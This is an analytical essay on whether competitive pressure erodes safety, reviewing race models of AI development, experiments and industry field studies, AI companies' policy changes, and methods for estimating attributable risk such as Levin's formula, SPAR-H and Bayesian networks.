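The 737 MAX is a convincing example of how competition can increase danger, but one case can't establish how often this happens or how large the effect is. Researchers have studied these questions using mathematical models, experiments on volunteers, and records of firms under different levels of competitive pressure. The models describe races to build powerful AI but contain no data, and almost none of the extensive data from the experiments and records is about AI.

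### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 runs a 30% risk.

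Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on a parameter of the model called enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win. It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance, and that happens at

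s = μ / (e × n)

where s is the safety level, μ the maximum capability and e the enmity. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity means less safety. A larger μ means more, because skill then decides the race and skimping gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

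| Number of teams | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know more about their own and their rivals' strength. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. A leader that can see a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, and in that version of the model its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. Halving the enmity in the three-team race lowers the risks to 0%, 25% and 32%.

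There are exceptions. Extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that gambles is then less likely to win. A race in which everyone's capability is public can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

All of these results depend on the subtraction in the score. Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety work slows teams down, so their model can't be evidence that it does. If careful engineering caught faults early and saved time, or if customers refused to buy from careless teams, the teams would have much less reason to cut safety work. If the assumption holds, the model is still useful for working out when the pressure would be worst.

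### When everyone shares the loss

It is natural to think that a bad enough catastrophe would make the racers hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In Tan's model, two players each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI first. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

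where V is the value of the AI, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe and I the cost of the investment. The term for the catastrophe is the same on both lines, since it would ruin both players whoever caused it. When a player compares the two lines the term cancels out, and going first is better whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose the investment costs 10, the AI is 80% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe costs 100. A player would deploy if the AI were worth more than 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the catastrophe cost 200, the upper threshold would rise to 62.5 and the lower one would stay at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from striking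 first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to refrain.

D cancels out only under the strong assumption that waiting does not change the danger, because the rival is certain to deploy a system that is just as likely to fail. If holding back created some chance that neither player would deploy, or gave the rival time to test, D would no longer cancel out. Abraham, Kavner and Moon had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2025 model, in which both players can settle on safe development if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since they model the choice before a race begins and Tan models it once the race is under way. Neither model establishes whether today's developers still have the earlier choice.

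Tan then considers a player that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of safety at 80% and the rival's at 75%, the threshold for deploying falls from 12.5 to 6.25, and a worse catastrophe would lower it further. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified moving fast by a belief that their own company is more competent at safety. The same algebra implies that a developer that thought its rival more careful should wait longer, but leaders of AI companies seldom describe a competitor as more careful.

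*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a third model, in which any number of firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda gives an explanation similar to Tan's in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A firm that drops out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

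In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra money always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. They also find that a firm which credibly commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down too. In Tan's basic model, the same restraint would just give the prize to the other player. The results again differ because of an assumption, this time about whether rivals respond.

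### Experiments on volunteers

Researchers can test directly whether real people behave worse when they compete, but for years their results conflicted. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an experiment with a competitive and a non-competitive version. They randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to the designs, about 400 to each. In one design, people solved puzzles and earned ten pence for every correct answer they reported. In the competitive version, anyone who reported more than a randomly chosen opponent earned another 70 pence. That team measured bad behaviour by how much people exaggerated, while other teams measured gifts to charity or generosity to other players.

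Competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations on average. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. A randomly chosen competitor would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100.

Results also varied between designs far more than chance would explain. Eight designs produced at least some evidence that competition harmed behaviour, and two that it improved it. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single new design could easily give a result anywhere between −0.48 and +0.31, so one striking laboratory study on either side is very weak evidence. In the half of the designs that other teams rated higher, the average effect was not clearly different from zero.

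One of the 45 teams looked at winners and losers separately and reported in The Conversation (2023) that only people who had lost a number-guessing game became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations. The team had not planned this analysis, and nobody had yet repeated it. If the finding is right, competitors who are falling behind are the ones to worry about. They are also the ones who gamble in Armstrong and colleagues' model when teams know their own strength.

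The average is weak evidence in either direction, because the participants were strangers playing for very small sums. More importantly, dishonesty isn't quite the behaviour at issue. A company can shorten its tests through a schedule that everyone involved considers reasonable, and the drift Rasmussen described can happen without anyone behaving badly.

### Firms that had more or less pressure

Records of real firms test the claim more directly. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' exhaust emissions and fixes the price of a test, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities. For each additional rival within 0.2 miles, a facility's pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher. The average pass rate was 93%, so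 only 7% of cars failed, and each additional rival meant that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed got through.

Rivals weren't assigned at random, and areas with many of them might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where rivals should make no difference. Some facilities test only the vehicles of a particular fleet and have no outside customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of nearby rivals. The researchers also compared cars by age, because the rules made it harder to fake a pass for cars from model year 2001 onwards. For older cars, each additional rival was associated with an increase of about 0.25 points in the pass rate. For newer cars the increase was roughly zero, even though the same garages tested both. The stricter procedure seems to have removed most of the effect of competitive pressure without reducing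 the pressure itself.

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* similarly reports more emissions cheating among carmakers where competition was fiercer.

The closest example of a race for a single prize comes from biology, where scientists compete to be first to publish a protein's three-dimensional shape. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a project that comes second is nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and its papers receive 21% fewer citations. Using a public database that scores the quality of every structure objectively, Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising proteins attracted more competition, and that scientists finished their structures faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, which suggests that the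 race causes it. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the poor structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. A developer may not be able to reverse a dangerous release the way a biologist can improve a poor structure.

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied a case where hurry injures workers, which they describe in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Investors punish a company that misses analysts' profit forecasts even slightly, so managers who are close to the forecast have a strong reason to cut spending or speed up work. Caskey and Ozel used official injury records to compare companies that just met their forecasts with all the others. The sample covered 868 firms and more than 35,000 yearly workplace reports, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Injury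 rates were about 12% higher at the firms that just met their forecasts. OHS Insider gives the absolute figures as one worker in 24 injured at those firms, compared with one in 27 at the others.

The gap was smaller in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms that relied on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. So pressure raised the danger less where an injury would hurt the firm more. This pressure came from investors, though, rather than rivals. The comparison is also imperfect, because some firms in the other group must have been trying just as hard to meet the forecast but missed it, so the true effect could be larger than 12%.

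However, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* links coverage by more analysts to fewer injuries, especially at firms with weak internal governance. Outsiders who watch a company closely can apparently both push it towards a profit target and notice when it neglects its workers.

In the airline industry, researchers can measure the outcome that matters most, accidents that can kill. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American carriers between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was 7.4% lower. For a typical carrier in the 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise in the simplest analysis but firmer when Rose compares each airline with its own record in other years. That comparison makes it less likely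 that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The link was strongest for the smaller carriers, and Rose found no clear effect for the largest.

Low profits are only a rough measure of competition. Airline deregulation is a more direct test. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and competition increased sharply. Rose's data show no rise in accident risk afterwards, though better aircraft may have hidden a small increase. The government had deregulated only the economic side of the business, and the FAA still regulated safety.

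Later work suggests that the relation isn't linear. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which had 915 accidents, many of them minor. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that the risk was highest for airlines very close to their profit target and fell by 7% for every 10% that they moved away from it, in either direction. Airlines far below their target were also safer, which Rose's result would not predict. Madsen's pattern fits the injury study better, since in both the danger is greatest where slightly less care might be enough to reach a goal. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, the leader takes least care when the second team is close behind. The settings are too different for this similarity to confirm the pattern, but it suggests that the closeness of a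 race may matter as well as the number of competitors.

### What AI developers have done

Evidence about AI companies is more directly relevant but much weaker. There are only a few of these companies, they all face much the same pressure, and none publishes a record of how long it tested each model and what the tests missed. Outsiders have to rely on reporting and the companies' own policies.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to pressure to release quickly and keep OpenAI's lead. One of them said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. That remark bears on the next arrow in the diagram, from shorter tests to missed flaws,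 for which there is hardly any other evidence. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. This could be true, since a week of automated tests may cover more than a month of manual ones, so the shorter testing time alone doesn't establish that testing became worse.

The written policies need less interpretation. In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model requires. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

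The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had already included something similar. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is Tan's cancellation in words. Because the danger exists whatever the company does, the company leaves it out of the decision.

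These clauses are conditional, and a company might never use them. But they show that at least two leading developers regard their safeguards as partly dependent on what rivals do. They also create a risk. Each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, so two companies with such clauses could each treat the other's relaxation as permission to relax its own.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would not train or release models beyond certain capability levels until the matching safeguards were ready. The new policy separates what Anthropic intends to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. The company also argued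 that the world could be less safe if the careful developers stopped and the others continued.

This is the clearest evidence about AI developers on the first arrow. Anthropic changed a safety commitment and named competition as one reason, along with slow government action and the difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a threshold. The stated motive deserves some caution, because a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise would find it convenient to blame its rivals. Dropping a commitment to pause also doesn't prove that Anthropic tested any particular model less.

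Whether the decision made sense depends on how rivals respond to a pause, which the models disagree about. If rivals ignore it, as in Tan's model, the company that pauses gives up its lead for no benefit. If they respond to a credible pause by slowing down, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect, Anthropic gave up one of the few ways a single company can make the race safer. Nobody has observed how rivals would respond, because no leading developer had invoked such a commitment before Anthropic withdrew its own.

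The financial pressure is easier to document. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. To earn that back, the leading developers have to outpace one another and keep customers from moving to cheaper models. This is good evidence that the incentive is very large, but it doesn't show how the companies respond to it.

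### Where competition rewards care

Competition can also make products safer. An airline loses customers after a crash, and Rose notes that its insurers and employees also have strong reasons to watch its safety. Companies that sell AI to hospitals or banks need it to be reliable, and a scandal could drive customers to a rival. Mills reports that people who expect a safe future for AI, including President Trump, point to the civil or criminal liability of companies that fail to make their products safe.

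The field studies support this argument, since earnings pressure had a weaker effect where injuries cost employers more. They also suggest that competition rewards safety only when buyers can see it and would suffer without it. Drivers in New York rewarded lenient garages because other people breathed the fumes. Airline passengers are on the aircraft themselves, so they have a strong reason to punish carelessness.

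AI falls on both sides of that line. A bank cares whether a model leaks its customers' data or invents figures, and developers compete to prevent that. The bank gains little from a developer's work to stop a system from helping a stranger make a pathogen, and it can't easily check that work. Liability has a similar gap, since a catastrophe could cost far more than any company owns, and in the worst case no court would be left to award damages. Tan thinks liability could still deter developers, because a developer releasing an unsafe system can't be sure whether the resulting disaster would be survivable. That seems right for companies that expect to be held liable for the smaller disasters. Liability would do less to restrain a company that expected to win everything if its gamble succeeded.

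Other critics doubt that developers or countries are in the kind of race the models describe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the familiar argument that if we don't build it, they will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But a country that expected racing to end in its own destruction would do better to stop if the other side stopped too, so the problem would be whether each could trust the other to stop. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in 2025 that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could help create one.

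This objection affects how to reduce competitive pressure more than whether the pressure is dangerous. Expecting to lose ground can lead a competitor to shorten a test even if the expectation is mistaken. If the critics are right, though, better information about what rivals are doing could relieve the pressure. That would be the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues' result, in which seeing a rival's strength usually makes matters worse. The effects differ because a competitor has reason to hurry when it learns that a rival is close behind, but reason to slow down when it learns that the rival isn't competing for the same prize.

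### From ordinary accidents to catastrophe

Together, the field studies are strong evidence that competitive pressure can erode ordinary safety. They come from unrelated industries, several include checks that make a coincidence unlikely, and the effect tends to shrink where rules are strict or harm is expensive. The effect is typically modest. Only just meeting a profit forecast was associated with about 12% more injuries, and a sizeable fall in an airline's margin with roughly 7% more accidents.

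The three-developer example uses a much larger effect. Its illustrative numbers have competitive pressure raising the chance that testing misses a serious flaw from 20% to 50%, and the chance that containment fails from 10% to 20%. A 12% increase, as in the injury study, would raise the chance of a missed flaw only from 20% to 22.4%. None of these studies found an effect large enough to double accidents or injuries, so the claim that pressure doubles a safeguard's failure rate at an AI company depends on an argument about how AI differs from other industries.

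Competition may be more dangerous among developers than among airlines. The prize for winning may be far larger than an airline's profit target, no regulator with the FAA's powers approves each release, and much of the harm would fall on people who are not customers. Airlines also learned from thousands of accidents, most of them survivable, while a developer might not get a second attempt. However, developers would be among the victims of a global catastrophe, whereas a garage owner who passes a dirty car barely notices the fumes. How much that restrains developers depends on whether they believe their own caution would prevent the catastrophe, and in Tan's model it would not.

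The step from shorter tests to missed flaws is also an extrapolation, resting on little more than one tester's recollection of GPT-4. Companies could provide better evidence without waiting for a disaster by recording how many hours of testing each model received, whether they expected a rival's release at the time, and which serious flaws users or researchers found afterwards. If models released in a hurry had more of those flaws, that would support both the link from competitive pressure to shorter tests and the link from shorter tests to missed flaws. Comparing releases from the same company would also get around the problem that all companies are under pressure, as long as the pressure rises and falls with the release calendar. The records would not reveal the effect of a constant fear of losing the whole race, because that fear would be present for every release.

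## Putting the factor into a risk estimate

Showing that competitive pressure weakens a safeguard isn't enough to establish how much the pressure adds to the chance of a catastrophe. If a test misses twice as many flaws, the added risk is small when serious flaws almost never occur and large when no other safeguard would catch them. To estimate the added risk, an analyst has to include the factor in a calculation of the whole pathway to catastrophe.

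The analyst first chooses a comparison world without the factor, then estimates the probability of each step of the pathway in both the actual world and the comparison world. Multiplying the probabilities along the pathway gives the risk in each world. Subtracting the comparison world's risk from the actual world's gives the risk attributable to the factor. Most of the inputs are uncertain, so the result should be a range.

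### The arithmetic

In the comparison world for the three-developer example, the companies still compete, but none expects to lose ground by taking more care. The numbers are illustrative, and each is conditional on the steps above it having happened.

| Step | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a serious flaw | 10% | 10% |
| Testing misses it | 20% | 50% |
| Containment fails | 10% | 20% |
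| Catastrophe, per release | 0.2% | 1% |

Pressure therefore makes a release five times as dangerous, raising its risk by 0.8 percentage points, from 0.2% to 1%. If pressure is present half the time, the average risk is 0.6%. Removing the pressure would lower that to 0.2%, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points, or two-thirds.

Epidemiologists call this share the population attributable fraction. Morton Levin published the usual formula for it in 1953, in a study of lung cancer:

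PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the proportion of the population exposed to the factor, and RR is the relative risk, or the risk with the factor divided by the risk without it. The population is all people for Levin and all releases in the example, whether or not they end in harm. With p at 0.5 and RR at 5, the formula gives 2/3. With the same RR, the fraction would be 29% if a tenth of releases took place under pressure and 80% if all of them did.

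The flaw rate does not appear in the formula. The fraction would still be two-thirds if only one system in a thousand had a serious flaw, so an analyst can know what share of a risk comes from a factor without knowing how large the risk is. Someone deciding whether to act needs both figures, because a factor can account for two-thirds of a risk that is negligible.

Levin's formula shows how much removing the factor would reduce risk only if the relative risk measures the factor's causal effect. If the companies under the most pressure also hired less experienced engineers, a raw comparison of releases would attribute the effects of both to pressure. The fraction also describes many releases taken together, so it doesn't show whether one particular catastrophe would have happened without the pressure.

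If pressure raised both failure rates by only 12%, the figure from the study of workplace injuries, a release under pressure would carry a risk of 0.25%. The attributable risk would fall to 0.05 percentage points and the attributable fraction to 11%. An analyst who didn't know whether this effect or the example's was closer to the truth would have to report an attributable risk between 0.05 and 0.8 percentage points.

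Suppose the flaw rate could be anything from 2% to 20%. The risk then lies between 0.04% and 0.4% without pressure, and between 0.2% and 2% with it. Although these ranges overlap, pressure multiplies the risk by five throughout, because the flaw rate is the same in both worlds, whatever it is. The analyst should therefore find the difference in risk at each flaw rate first, and only then work out the range of that difference, which is 0.16 to 1.6 percentage points.

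### Multipliers for human error

The hardest number to justify is the factor's effect on each step, such as the rise from 20% to 50% in the chance that testing misses a flaw. Nuclear engineers similarly need to know how much more often a control-room operator makes mistakes when hurried or tired. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* describes a procedure, developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that starts with a basic error rate and adjusts it for the conditions. The reference page *SPAR-H* gives the basic rates as 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out a known procedure.

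The analyst multiplies the basic error rate by a number for each of eight conditions, including the time available, stress, experience and the quality of procedures. With invented multipliers of 5 for a shortage of time and 2 for stress, the error rate for diagnosis would rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. In the three-developer example, pressure has a multiplier of 2.5 for testing and 2 for containment, which multiply to give the factor of five.

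An analyst would have to account for competitive pressure through the conditions it affects, such as time and stress, because it is not one of the eight conditions itself. The analyst therefore also needs to estimate how much time the pressure takes away.

Multipliers are easy to use, but their basis is weak. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* set out to document where the numbers came from because the official guidance did not explain this clearly, even though industry and regulators were already using the multipliers widely. Multiplying may also count the same problem twice when conditions overlap, as when people who are short of time are also stressed, which is usually the case. Groth (2009), in a University of Maryland dissertation, found such dependencies in almost every set of conditions that analysts use, but few methods allowed for them. Groth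 argued that modelling how the conditions cause one another would be more accurate than adjusting the multipliers.

The NRC has since developed a new method, IDHEAS-ECA. According to the NRC, it draws on data from nuclear operations and simulators, other industries, experiments and expert judgement. The agency also paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for how the method adjusts error rates. AI developers have no comparable data on how often hurried testers miss flaws.

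### From the fire to the boardroom

The Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Workers had removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Gas escaped and exploded. The blast broke through walls designed to resist fire but not explosions. Nearby platforms kept pumping oil and gas towards the blaze.

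Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford, analysed the disaster in *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* (1993). She worked backwards through three layers, starting with the physical events, such as the leak and the failure of the walls. For each event, she identified the human decisions and actions that made it more likely, and then looked for the features of the organisation that explained those decisions.

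Paté-Cornell argued that the fire resulted from many mistakes and doubtful choices, not unforeseeable bad luck, and traced most of them to the company's organisation, procedures and culture. The organisational problems included a design with too little redundancy and poor management of the trade-off between production and safety. The company also put financial pressure on its production side in a way that led to poor inspection and maintenance. This pressure is an indirect factor, like competitive pressure.

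The companion paper, *Risk analysis and risk management for offshore platforms*, found that including the extra layers also reveals more possible remedies. An engineer who looked only at the physical events might add a backup system, while one who traced those events back to the organisation might also change the maintenance procedures.

With Dean Murphy, Paté-Cornell later turned the layers into a formula:

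P(accident | management) = Σ P(accident | action) × P(action | management)

The sum covers every action people might take. The same method can give the 50% in the three-developer example. Suppose, again for illustration, that managers under pressure cut the tests short three times in four, that short tests miss 60% of serious flaws, and that full tests miss 20%. Then testing misses 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Splitting the figure this way makes it easier to check, because a company's schedules would show how often it shortened tests even if nobody knew how many flaws the short tests missed.

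### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network extends this to pathways with many branches. The analyst draws each condition or event as a node and each influence as an arrow, then gives every node a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. Organisational conditions can also be nodes. In the three-developer example, one arrow would run from competitive pressure to test length, another from test length to whether testing misses the flaw, and a third from competitive pressure to whether containment fails.

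The network can then show what an intervention would do. Suppose a law makes every company run its tests in full. Testing goes back to missing only 20% of flaws, but the pressure still weakens containment, so under this pressure the risk of a release falls from 1% to 0.4%.

Learning that a company ran full tests affects a risk estimate differently from forcing it to run them. If the company chose to run them, that is evidence that it was not under pressure. With the figures above, the probability of pressure falls from 50% to 20%, so we should also expect better containment. If the law forced the company to run them, the probability of pressure stays at 50% and we have no reason to expect better containment. Statisticians mark this difference with "do". In a network, we represent the legal requirement by deleting the arrow into the node that the law controls.

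*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using these networks to decide when the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks has become intolerable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out practical limits. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent a race in which each company's haste alarms the others. The tables also grow quickly. A node with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 rows, and somebody has to supply a probability for each.

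### Adapting the method to AI

Engineers call the wider method probabilistic risk assessment. It breaks a rare disaster into smaller failures that are easier to estimate, then combines the estimates. Its first large-scale use was the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The method works best when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine might fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose AI system.

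Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They have assessors trace paths from the features of an AI system, such as its capabilities and what it can access, to harms in society, and write down the assumptions at every step. For risks without a track record, they use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question", so they cover many dangers roughly rather than a few precisely.

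Broad bands suit risks that nobody can measure precisely, but they can hide the effect of a risk factor. If one band ran from 0.1% to 1%, both figures in the three-developer example would fall inside it, and the pressure would seem to add no risk. An analyst should estimate the ratio between the risk with the pressure and the risk without it before assigning either to a band.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, describes the method closest to the subtraction. It first estimates the harm from attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then how much AI adds. It breaks a cyberattack into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each tactic succeeds, and the damage. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each of these quantities. A Monte Carlo simulation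 then draws thousands of combinations from these estimates to produce a distribution of the total damage.

They compare a world with AI to one without it. To measure the effect of competitive pressure, an analyst would keep the AI in both worlds and change only the safeguards, running the model first with the safeguards developers build under pressure and then with those they would build without it. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method covers diffuse risks that develop through cascading effects, so it would suit a single disastrous release better than the gradual weakening of society that Kasirzadeh describes.

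Much of the input has to come from experts, and few people know both AI and the field it threatens. Experts also have biases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that they may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. Murray and colleagues therefore also try using language models to make estimates, after checking them against human experts. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that it is circular, because systems like the ones being assessed would be estimating the danger.

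Jackson and colleagues, whose review draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also expect the comparison world to become harder to observe, because as attackers adopt AI, there will be fewer attacks without it to serve as a baseline. This problem already exists for competitive pressure, since every leading AI developer is under it. The estimates in the column headed "without pressure" have to come from other industries, from quiet periods between releases, or from judgement.

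### Two estimates for great-power war

Two researchers have estimated how much great-power war, as a risk factor, contributes to existential risk, using opposite approaches. Ord started from the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century, which he put at about one in six in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. By Ord's estimate, guaranteed peace between the great powers would remove a tenth of that risk. This is one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points, which is more than his figure for all natural risks combined.

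Ord's other estimates offer a rough check. He put the risk from AI at 10% and from engineered pandemics at one in 30, which together make up about 13 of the 17 percentage points. If peace worked only through these two, it would have to reduce each by about an eighth. That seems possible, but nothing in the interview shows it is right.

Stephen Clare started from the pathways. After writing Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* for an organisation that advises donors, Clare published a model in 2022 that follows several routes from great-power conflict to existential catastrophe. They include nuclear war, new weapons, a victor that imposes its values permanently, and a second disaster that strikes a weakened world. Clare put the total at between 1% and 2% before 2100, with more than 99% of it coming through weapons that nobody has yet invented. For those weapons, the model has two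 versions of the same path:

| Step | If no great-power war occurs | If one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops the weapons | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Someone uses them, on purpose or by accident | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Their use leads to existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

Clare described the 1% to 2% as the chance of an existential disaster "due to" great-power war. But the first column shows that the weapons could destroy humanity's prospects even in a peaceful century, so the total risk along these paths is not the amount that war adds to the risk.

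Numbers within Clare's ranges illustrate the size of the gap. Suppose there is a 75% chance that someone develops the weapons. Without a war, suppose the chance of use is 15% and the chance of catastrophe after use is 4%. With a war, suppose those chances are 50% and 7%. The risk is then 0.45% without a war and 2.6% with one. Clare thought a serious war between great powers was about 35% likely by 2100, which makes the average risk 1.2%, within the published range. Guaranteeing peace would lower the risk to 0.45%, a reduction of about 0.8 percentage points. Counting only the catastrophes that follow a war gives 0.9%, which also slightly overstates the reduction, because a few of them would have happened without the war.

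The close match Clare noted between the 1% to 2% and Ord's estimate is weaker support than it looks. Ord's figure is a difference, while Clare's is a total. Ord's also rests partly on the idea that countries at peace would cooperate better against other dangers, which Clare's model leaves out. The two estimates are not fully independent either, since according to Founders Pledge's summary of the earlier report, the researchers calibrated its model against the few existing estimates.

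### What happens to a pathway that the model leaves out

Clare left out the effects of tension that stops short of war because it was unclear whether they raise or lower the risk overall. Hostile governments may cooperate less and develop dangerous technology faster. But governments that distrust one another may also follow different policies, so that they don't all make the same mistake, and fear can speed up work on defences as well as weapons.

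Leaving a path out of the sum sets its contribution to zero. That may be a fair central estimate if tension is about as likely to help as to harm, but it hides the possibility that the effect is large. It also changes the other paths' shares of the risk, since new weapons account for more than 99% only because the model has no path for failed cooperation. In Founders Pledge's summary, the same researcher's work does include such a path, and attributes most of the risk to emerging technologies and the breakdown of cooperation.

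Putting bounds on the missing path would show how much the estimate depends on it. For example, if tension could do anything from reducing the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by 5% to raising them by 20%, its effect on Ord's combined figure for the two would range from −0.7 to +2.7 percentage points. This range is invented, but it is wide enough for the missing path to outweigh everything in Clare's model. An analyst who doesn't trust any such range can work out a break-even point instead. With Ord's figures, tension would add one percentage point if it raised those two risks by about 8%, and readers can judge whether that seems likely.

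Another option, when it is unclear whether a factor raises or lowers the risk, is to use separate scenarios. The analyst could calculate the risk once assuming that tension mainly blocks cooperation and once assuming that it mainly speeds up defences, then report both results without averaging them.

Jackson and colleagues note that many current AI risk models may effectively give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. This holds for the risk in a single world, but not for the difference in risk between a world with the factor and one without it. The missing scenarios may include some in which the factor reduces risk, and a model that left those out would overestimate the attributable risk.

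Clare's later work deals with the omission more clearly. In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a guide for people choosing careers, Clare puts the chance that war does serious damage to the long-term future this century at between 0.05% and 2%. Clare adds that this estimate covers only catastrophes that war causes directly, and that a breakdown in cooperation could increase other risks.

### Whether the numbers are only guesses

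The later range is so wide because different methods gave very different answers. In the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's statistical model of past wars, each war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone, so fifty wars in a century would mean a 1.5% chance of extinction. Clare also added up rough guesses for conventional war and each kind of weapon, which gave 0.025%, a sixtieth as much. Clare thought Braumoeller's figure was too high, partly because it extrapolates to a war more than a hundred times as deadly as the Second World War.

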